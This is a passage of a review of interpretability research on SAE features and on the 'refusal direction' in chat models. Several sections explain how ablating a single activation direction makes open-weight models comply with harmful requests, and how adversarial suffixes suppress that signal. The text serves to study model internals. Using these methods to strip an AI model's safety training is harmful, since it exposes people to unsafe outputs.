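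Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention heads in later layers that carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attend more to known names. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and raising the known-name feature increased it. This suggests that the unknown-name feature works partly by blocking the retrieval of facts. But they measured attention and refusals in separate experiments, so they did not show whether the drop in attention causes the refusals.

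### Are features causally necessary?

Ferrando and colleagues studied a few features closely. Three studies from 2026 edited features in bulk to find out how typical such effects are.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that stand for a single word because the effect of removing them can be predicted exactly from their labels. For example, removing the feature for "seven" should lower the logit of "seven". They found these features by comparing decoder directions with the model's token vectors, then ablated them in 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a family of SAEs. Each control was a random feature from the same SAE whose average activity was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-word features lowered their word's logit significantly more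 than ablating the controls did.

"Necessary" is a strong word for effects of this size. The average fall was 0.52 for numbers and 0.22 for function words, but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, which made up half the features. A fall of 0.06 lowers a word's odds by about 6 per cent.

The selection method could also have produced some of the effect. Gemma models use the same vectors to embed input tokens and score output tokens, so if a direction resembles a word's vector, subtracting it in a late layer will lower that word's logit almost automatically. Cho and colleagues checked for this with controls that resembled token vectors equally closely, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

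In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but early ablations did much more to disturb the layers after them. A researcher who looks only at the final logits will therefore tend to underrate early features.

They also seemed to depend on the SAE. After an ablation in the two Llama Scope pairings, 96 to 98 per cent of the features' words kept a rank, read from the edited layer, within twice their previous one. For Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62 to 71 per cent. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are redundant, with other features in the layer carrying the same information. But ablating a feature that contributes very little would also leave the ranks of its words largely unchanged. The full-depth tests of Llama Scope used only Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of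 the same size, so the difference may come from the models rather than the SAEs.

Comparisons within one model are more informative. On the Gemma models, features from BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the total number of active features across many tokens, had larger effects than features for the same words from Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU. Yet when Cho and colleagues varied only the activation function, JumpReLU features had larger effects than TopK ones. Something else in the training must matter, and a causal result from one SAE may not hold for another SAE trained on the same model.

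### Features with a function but no fixed effect

Hoang and colleagues asked whether a feature has the same effect every time. They compared two groups of features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. "Value-like" features help the model recall which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the right answer changes each time.

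They first ablated the pointer-like features as a group, keeping the reconstruction error. On a task that assigns labels to made-up combinations of words, removing nine features cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent. Removing control groups matched for size, frequency and strength of activity left accuracy at 94 per cent on average across twenty groups. The effect varied widely between SAEs and tasks, and the smallest drop was 4 points.

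Hoang and colleagues then removed each feature separately in up to 64 contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. If a feature always pushes the output the same way, these changes should point in one direction. Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features behaved this way. Most of the others had scattered effects or fitted none of the defined patterns. Value-like features were more orderly. Depending on the SAE, 14 to 36 per cent of those with enough data had effects confined to a few dimensions. But only 25 of more than 10,000 value-like features had effects that consistently pointed in one direction.

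The pointer-like result has a natural explanation. A feature that helps copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another. Its decoder direction is fixed, but the later layers combine it with whatever the prompt contains. Such a feature can be important to the model and still fail a test of whether it promotes particular words.

The two groups had no features in common, so features seem to divide by what they do as well as by what they mean. However, Hoang and colleagues used a different method to select each group, and they do not claim that the whole dictionary splits this way.

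### Reading a function from the weights

Researchers can also predict a feature's effects without running any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng multiply each decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, which scores how strongly the feature would directly promote each token. One feature in Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" among its top tokens. They do the same with the encoder and the input vectors to find the tokens that would activate the feature. They also use the next layer's attention weights to calculate whether the feature changes what a token attends to or how much attention it attracts.

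About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent set of tokens, though this share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. These features were most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly detected input tokens, while those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens.

Ablations supported the predictions. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent set of tokens changed its top token's logit more than removing a control did. Features predicted to play a role in attention also affected attention far more than their controls did, often by a factor of more than 40.

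That factor is probably inflated. The attention controls had decoder directions of the same length, but the size of an edit also depends on how active the feature is. Liu and Deng ran each test on the prompt where the chosen feature was most active, while the control only had to be active on that prompt.

### Ablating a large set: narrative features

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, used ablation to study how models represent stories. They selected 2,529 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B that were more active on more story-like text. Removing these features made the models worse at predicting text, and the effect was larger for more story-like passages.

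The ablation also changed what the models wrote. Llama's output fell by 1.53 points on a five-point scale for the presence of characters who act and feel, compared with 0.06 points for random sets of the same size. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of outputs without knowing which ablation had produced which. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the output from the random ablation to be more story-like.

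The random sets are a weak control because Liu and colleagues matched them for the number of features but not for layer or strength, and because a random set from a sparse dictionary removes very little. The side-effect measurements are more convincing. Compared with random ablation, removing the narrative features lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 9.1 points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. It lowered accuracy on elementary science questions no more than random ablation did.

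The features are therefore useful for controlling how story-like the output is, but their individual roles are much less clear. Some of the features most correlated with narrative had labels about punctuation and the ends of sentences. Removing the features associated with characters disrupted the sequence of events more than removing those associated with events.

### When an edit works through an unused path

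An edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still give a false picture of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output *y*:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

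Activation patching can also copy the value along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which carries the input to the output. The patch took the difference between the runs from the first unit and put part of it into the second, which the network does not normally use.

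Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as it would if the edit had erased the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentence says that Mary and John went shopping, then that John gave some milk to someone, and stops just before the recipient's name. The model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model tracks the position of the repeated name, and one MLP layer along that path seemed to contribute little. They nevertheless found a direction in that layer, and patching it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent.

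Two further tests exposed the problem. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix ignores should have made no difference, but it shrank the effect to 13.5 per cent. Patching the whole layer raised the preference for the right name by 8 per cent. A direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Its effect was 141 per cent, or 128 per cent without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore, and patching the whole activation had an effect of 124 per cent. Values above 100 mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

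A fair objection is that "used" and "unused" depend on how one describes the toy network. Rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network but point out that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

SAE features are less exposed to this problem in one respect, because an SAE learns its directions only by reconstructing activations, whereas Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that changed the output. But a researcher who tests thousands of SAE features and reports the one with the largest effect is also searching for directions that change the output. Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely in the residual stream, which most of the SAEs discussed here read. Even there, adding a large vector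 carries a related risk, since it can activate paths that are inactive on ordinary text.

### When removing a used feature changes nothing

Conversely, a feature may be in use even if ablating it has no effect. Suppose a later component outputs 1 whenever at least one of two features is active, and both are active. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both look irrelevant when tested one at a time, but removing both changes the output to 0. Another path to the same output may also become active only after the edit, as in the hydra effect.

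Removing features in groups can reveal such redundancy, but there are too many groups to test them all. Hoang and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features, which has about 2.1 billion pairs. They narrowed the search by choosing features active on at least 90 per cent of a task's examples. Their group ablations show that these features matter together, but not that each one is necessary.

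## The refusal direction experiment of 2024

When several features do the same job, removing one at a time may reveal little. Another approach is to edit a direction that captures their combined effect. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found one such direction in the residual stream of each of 13 chat models. Removing it made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

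*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview posted in April 2024, explains that the researchers first looked for a refusal circuit, using activation patching to identify the neurons and attention heads involved. They found the rough outlines of one but learned little from it. They then tried the simpler hypothesis that many different harmful requests all cause the model to express one intermediate feature, and that this feature triggers the refusal. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should induce refusal.

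### Finding the direction

The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful requests from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and averaged them within each group. The difference-in-means is the harmful average minus the harmless average, and dividing it by its length gives a direction:

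$$\delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{\delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

Suppose activations have only two entries, the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0). The direction's second entry is 0 because the second activation entry has the same average in both groups, however much it varies between prompts.

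Ablating the direction means subtracting whatever part of an activation lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

The activation (2.5, 1.2) has a component of 2.5 along (1, 0), which ablation removes, leaving (0, 1.2). Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise add it back. For the reverse intervention, they added the difference δ at a single layer. In the example, this turns a harmless activation of (0.8, 1.1) into (2.8, 1.1), which is close to the harmful average along the direction.

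Each layer gives a different difference-in-means, so the researchers had to choose among many candidates. Using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, they kept only candidates that induced refusal when added and hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests when ablated. They also excluded the last layers, where a direction might represent only the words that open a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they picked the one whose ablation reduced refusal most, then tested it on separate sets of requests.

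Choosing a direction by its effect on the output risks the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. The risk is smaller here because Arditi and colleagues chose from a limited list of differences-in-means instead of searching every possible direction. Each item on the list is a difference in the model's average activations on ordinary prompts.

### Why not use a probe?

A probe trained on the same 256 prompts would also have given a direction and might have separated the two groups better. But the best direction for reading a concept may not be the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the reading direction a filter and the direction of change a pattern, following a distinction from neuroimaging.

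For example, suppose a model adds (1, 0) to the activation when a request is harmful, and independently adds a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) that depends on the request's length. The best direction for a probe is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the length direction and so unaffected by length. The difference-in-means is (1, 0), because length averages out. Adding the difference-in-means to an activation would change only harm, while adding the probe's direction would raise harm by 1.25 and also lower length by 0.75.

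In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Sam Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions that separate true statements from false ones. Difference-in-means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, but editing activations along its directions changed the models' outputs more.

The blog post *diff in means*, from the research group EleutherAI, also gives a mathematical argument for using δ. What the model treats as harmful may differ from what the dataset labels as harmful, so the post assumes only that the model's concept is a linear function of the activation and that this function predicts the labels better than a constant guess would. Such a function must have a higher average on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, so adding δ to an activation always raises it. For any direction that is not a positive multiple of δ, some concept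 that meets these assumptions would fall when the researcher meant to raise it.

The same post cites a proof that making the two averages equal is necessary and sufficient to erase all the information about a two-way label that a linear classifier can use. In the worked example, ablation moves both averages to (0, 1), so no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, though a nonlinear one might.

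### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablating the direction on harmful requests tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it on harmless requests tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that neither property implies the other. If a model refused only when two signals were present, removing either would stop the refusal, but adding one to a prompt that had neither would not cause it. If either signal alone could cause refusal, each would be sufficient but neither would be necessary.

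The direction passed both tests. Llama 3 8B refused 95 of 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench before the ablation and 1 afterwards, and refusals fell sharply in the other models too. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical phrase such as "I'm sorry". Incoherent text would also lack those phrases, so they had a second model judge whether the answers were unsafe. Its judgements confirmed that the ablated models often complied.

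The unedited models refused almost none of 100 harmless requests, and adding the direction made them refuse most of them. One example in the preview post is a request to Gemma 7B for five books about machine learning. With the direction added, the model refused, and its reply described helping as "unethical and potentially harmful".

The experiment shows that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal when the model is given a chat request, but not whether it is sufficient in other kinds of text. The harmless prompts were instructions to an assistant, in the same chat format as the harmful ones. If refusal needs both a sign of harm and a request that can be refused, the harmless prompts already supplied the request.

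The result is more convincing because the edit was relatively small. Ferrando and colleagues added a very large vector, but Arditi and colleagues added only the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The edited activations therefore stayed near values that the model produces by itself along this direction.

In the preview, the researchers chose each direction only by how well ablating it stopped refusals. The same direction also induced refusals, although they had not selected for that. The published paper made this effect one of its selection criteria, so the direction's success at inducing refusals is a less independent check there.

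Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour was already a well-known idea. According to the preview post, Zou and colleagues had raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in 2023 by adding a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B. Rimsky and colleagues had shifted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about refusing, but could not stop it refusing in free text. Arditi and colleagues were therefore not surprised that they could induce refusal. Their new result was that ablating one direction blocks refusal across many models. One of the project's supervisors later wrote that even this had not seemed a big deal at the time, because it was "standard wisdom" that most concepts correspond to single directions. The finding also showed that safety training in open-weight models was fragile.

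### Zero is not the harmless average

In the worked example, ablation sets the activation along the direction to 0, but the average harmless activation is 1. Ablation therefore overshoots and does not turn a harmful request's activation into a typical harmless one. If the harmful and harmless averages were 12 and 10 instead of 3 and 1, the gap would still be 2, but ablation would move a typical harmful activation by 12. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning in a model.

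Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, proposed moving the activation to the harmless average instead and adding a chosen multiple α of the difference:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r + (\mu_{\text{harmless}} \cdot r)\,r + \alpha\,\delta$$

With α = 0, the activation (2.5, 1.2) becomes (1, 1.2), which matches the harmless average along the direction. With α = 1, it becomes (3, 1.2), which matches the harmful average. The title of their paper comes from the constant term, which lets an affine function have its zero point anywhere, whereas a linear function must be zero at the origin.

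The difference mattered most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made this model output random characters. When Marshall and colleagues used the harmless average as the reference point instead, the model wrote coherent text and no longer refused. They inspected the activations and found that plain ablation was a much stronger edit in this model than in Llama 2. Plain ablation seems to have worked in the original transformer experiments partly because zero happened to be close enough to the harmless average.

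The affine edit also gives a stricter test of how much the direction controls. Adding δ takes a typical harmless activation from 1 to 3 and a typical harmful one from 3 to 5, so the resulting value still depends on the prompt. The affine edit puts both at the same value. If the direction alone determined whether the model refuses, harmful and harmless requests would have the same refusal rate after this edit at every value of α.

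In Llama 3 8B this was nearly true, but only at values of α somewhat below 0 and above 1. Between them, the model still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that ablation may not remove all the information about harm. A more sophisticated erasure method did not help, and often made the results worse. They got better control than with plain addition on the other models they tested, ten in all, although no method worked fully on some of them. So even with the reference point corrected, one direction accounts for most but not quite all of the difference in refusal.

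### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues checked the ablated models for side effects with four standard tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC covers grade-school science, GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer wrongly.

On the first three, most models scored about the same as before. In the largest model of each family, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in those five models.

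Arditi and colleagues attribute the fall to the content of TruthfulQA, which has categories on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. These are close to the topics that chat models learn to refuse, so a change in refusal could easily change the answers. They also cite earlier work that found a similar fall after researchers used further training to remove a model's safety training. If they are right, the lower score is part of the intended effect, and the direction influences how a model answers questions about sensitive topics as well as whether it refuses them.

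Such tests cover only part of what a chat model does. Most have a single right answer, so a model could keep its scores while its longer answers got worse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that coherence is hard to measure and that every metric they used has flaws.

### What does the direction represent?

The "refusal direction" is named for the effect of editing it, which changes whether a model refuses requests. Arditi and colleagues use the name for convenience and do not claim to know what the direction represents. It could represent refusal, harm or danger, or something with no simple description.

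The difference-in-means cannot separate harm from refusal, because the two usually occur together in the data. Chat models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so anything that tracks either harm or refusal will differ between the two averages. Separating them would require harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

After the edit, Gemma refused an innocent request and described it as harmful. The edit may have strengthened a representation of harm, or it may have triggered refusal directly. Gemma's wording fits both explanations, because chat models usually explain refusals by calling the request harmful.

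Some evidence suggests that the direction represents harm. Arditi and colleagues found that it already distinguished harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have not yet had the chat training that teaches a model to refuse. Chat training may therefore have connected an existing representation of harm to refusal. This would fit the preview post's suggestion that the search for a refusal circuit had gone badly because fine-tuning seems mostly to adjust existing circuits, and so may not build a separate one for refusal.

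Other evidence suggests that the direction represents refusal. Zou and colleagues had tested their harmfulness directions on requests with an adversarial suffix, which is text added to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The directions still identified the requests as harmful, although the model refused less often. A model can therefore represent harm accurately without refusing. If the refusal direction represented only harm, a suffix should leave it mostly unchanged.

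### A suffix that suppresses the direction

Arditi and colleagues tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction, using only one suffix and one model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how strongly the activations at the end of the prompt expressed the refusal direction. The random suffix made little difference, but the adversarial suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests.

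To find which parts of the model write the direction, they then calculated how much each attention head contributed along it and focused on the heads that contributed most. On ordinary harmful requests, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the suffix was present, their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, and they wrote much less of the direction.

The two changes are related because a head's attention weights sum to one, so the more it attends to the suffix, the less it can attend to the request. Suppose a head gives 80 per cent of its attention to request tokens whose value vectors contribute 5 along the direction, and the rest to tokens that contribute nothing. Its output along the direction is then 0.8 × 5 = 4. If only 10 per cent of its attention stays on the request, the output falls to 0.5, even though the representation of the request has not changed.

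This explains how a model could keep the information that a request is harmful and still not refuse. The information remains at the request's tokens, but little of it reaches the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. On this account, the results of Zou and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues are compatible, although the two groups used different models and different methods to find a direction.

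The study is observational. Arditi and colleagues did not force the heads' attention back to the request to see whether refusal returned, so other changes caused by the suffix may have contributed to the loss of refusal. They also caution that they tested only one suffix on one small model, so their findings are not a general account of how adversarial suffixes work.

### How the method differs from an SAE

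A difference-in-means gives one direction for a contrast that the researcher has already chosen, so unlike an SAE, it cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. It takes far less data and compute than training an SAE, since 256 prompts were enough here, and the researcher can test the resulting direction in an experiment right away.

It also always produces a direction, because the average activations of any two sets of prompts will differ somewhat, even if the prompts were divided at random. The direction therefore means little until researchers edit it and test the result on new prompts.

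In the preview post, Arditi and colleagues also gave evidence that does not involve editing. They pooled the harmful and harmless activations and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. This component separated the two groups, and after a certain layer it was almost identical to the difference-in-means direction. They regard this as strong evidence that the model represents refusal in one dimension. It is weaker evidence than the ablation results, because they built the dataset from two contrasting groups, and whatever separates the groups probably accounts for much of the variation.

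Nor can the method show what the direction is made of, because one concept and a sum of several can give the same difference. In terms of an SAE, with bars for averages over each group of prompts, the difference-in-means is

$$\delta = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i + \left(\bar e^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar e^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)$$

Every feature whose average strength differs between the groups adds its own direction to the sum, and so does any difference in the reconstruction error. A result that looks like one variable to someone editing the model may therefore combine many, including some that reflect the wording of the datasets rather than refusal.

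Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. They think their extraction method is probably not the best, and they did not test the leading proprietary models of the time. They also did not explain how a model computes the direction from harmful text or how later layers turn it into a refusal. Other directions may control refusals that the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts does not cover, such as refusals of tasks a model cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal.

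## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues tested whether ablating a direction stops refusals and whether adding it causes them. More than one direction in a network can pass both tests. For example, a network might refuse whenever the first two entries of an activation add up to more than 5, with harmful requests producing (3, 4) in those entries and harmless ones (0, 0). Ablating the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (3, 0), so either edit stops the refusal. Adding 6 along either direction makes the network refuse harmless requests. A researcher who found one of these directions could reasonably call it the refusal direction and never look for the other.

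### Searching for more directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They searched by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations, starting from a random direction and adjusting it towards three goals. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and ablating it should stop the model refusing harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

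The optimised directions had smaller side effects, including on TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues had attributed the fall in TruthfulQA scores to the test's sensitive topics. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised one lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the fall was about 40 per cent smaller on average with the optimised direction. Some of the original fall therefore came from the choice of direction rather than the loss of refusal.

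Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that affect refusal. They looked for cones, which consist of every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because the negative entry would work against refusal. In the imaginary network above, every direction in this cone passes both tests.

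The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and editing the model along each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Some directions worked better than others, and more of the samples had weak effects in higher-dimensional cones. Adding dimensions weakened the effects less in larger Qwen models, perhaps because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one). In Gemma 2 2B, the effects weakened sharply beyond four dimensions.

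A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. The imaginary network has a two-dimensional cone, yet its decision depends on a single sum. Perpendicular directions can also affect each other through later layers. For example, a layer that adds the first entry of an activation to the second turns (2, 1) into (2, 3). If a researcher ablates the direction (1, 0) before this layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), and the layer leaves it unchanged. The second entry ends at 1 instead of 3, although the ablated direction was perpendicular to it. In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

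They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to their search as an extra goal, they found several directions that barely affected one another's expression and still influenced refusal more than random vectors did. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than the last. Their best evidence that refusal has more than one contributor comes from Gemma 2 2B, where ablating several of these directions together had a larger effect than ablating one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect.

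It is less certain how much the model relies on these directions when nobody is editing it. A search that rewards changes in the output can produce the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Directions perpendicular to the difference-in-means also call for caution, because harmful and harmless requests have the same average along them at the layer and token where researchers computed that difference. Such a direction must work through other layers or tokens, through differences between individual prompts, or by pushing activations to unusual values.

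Wollschläger and colleagues showed that changing the prompt, without editing activations, can weaken one of their independent directions, though they had optimised the text to do this. They also trained all their directions towards the same target responses, which they had generated by editing the model along the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

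### Separating harm from refusal

Several directions could affect refusal because they represent different steps towards it, such as recognising harm and then declining to answer. The 2024 experiment could not separate these steps because it lacked harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) added both kinds of request in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

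They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. At each token they built one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster was closer to unusual cases, such as harmful requests the model accepted. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests tended to group together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, requests grouped by whether the model refused them, so accepted harmful requests were closer to the accepted harmless ones.

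Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts that got past a model's refusal training produced a weak refusal signal, though the harm signal was still strong. This fits the explanation that adversarial suffixes work because too little information about harm reaches the end of the prompt.

They computed a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not tell the directions apart. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. To classify a request as harmful, the model then had to give an answer that sounds like agreement.

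When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model's answer tended to change from "No" to "Certainly", but it generally stayed at "No" when they added the refusal direction. They conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mostly triggers the surface form of a refusal.

The change to "Certainly" is stronger evidence than the "No" answer. "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but it is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction could favour it whatever the model's judgement. This can't explain the change to "Certainly", which a push towards refusal words would have made less likely.

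But that effect is more reliable in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the test and found that the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it at first reversed 23 per cent, but none once the size of the edit was matched to a random-direction control. The evidence from the two token positions is observational but doesn't depend on this test. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between the two directions and describes a training method that ties them together to make refusals more robust.

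### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse harmless questions they cannot answer, as Gemma did with invented names. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these refusals share a mechanism with safety refusals.

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set has a knowledge prompt and a safety prompt, which the model should refuse, and a control for each with nearly the same wording, which it should answer. One template asks how to find a phone number. The target is fictional in the knowledge prompt and real but sensitive in the safety prompt. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models behaved as intended. The models were chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a copy of each trained further in both kinds of refusal.

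For each kind, they subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they were most alike. Unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction extends 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them, and describe the common part as dominant. These figures follow from the cosine similarity, so they add no new information, and even two perpendicular directions would each extend 0.71 along their halfway line. A cosine similarity of 0.75 means that the directions overlap heavily but still differ substantially.

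The overlap was also asymmetric. A probe trained to tell refused safety prompts from their controls was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time on knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge prompts was right only 58 to 63 per cent of the time on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This may be because the knowledge probe learned to detect made-up names, which do not help identify dangerous requests.

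The two kinds of refusal diverged in the last few layers. There, their common direction promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between them separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

Steering gives this some support. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate on the controls, strongly in the retrained Llama and less in Gemma. In the example outputs, the part specific to each kind changed the reason the model gave. But the common part in the earlier layers might represent something short of a commitment, such as that there is some problem with the request, and adding it would still cause refusals.

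### What the decision depends on

If harm and refusal are separate, the next question is how much of a model's knowledge about right and wrong influences its refusals. Reblitz-Richardson studied this mainly in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training.

The experiment used pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching between the two requests and measured how far this moved the activation along the refusal direction and along a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

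The next step was to copy only the part of the activity along a few directions for moral content, found by contrasting moral and neutral texts. The table shows the share of the full effect that remained.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and only slightly on the model's wider moral representation.

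The refusal curve levelled off in both batches of requests, but with only 42 pairs, the gap between refusal and judgement could be due to chance. The only confidence interval given for such a difference runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the question. The harm direction also accounts for only about a third of the effect on refusal. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that broad moral content contributes little than that harm explains the rest.

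Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. In a similar test at layer 12, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of that on judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Ablating Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while random ablations left it at about 75. In OLMo-3 the corresponding ablation did not reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B fell between the two, but there were too few pairs to place it more precisely.

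The same ablation removed refusal completely in OLMo-3 and Qwen but only about halved it in Llama. Differences between the experiments reduce the apparent conflict with the 2024 result. Arditi and colleagues used Llama 3 and ablated the direction at every layer, while Reblitz-Richardson used Llama 3.1 and changed the weights at only one layer, so other layers could still write the direction.

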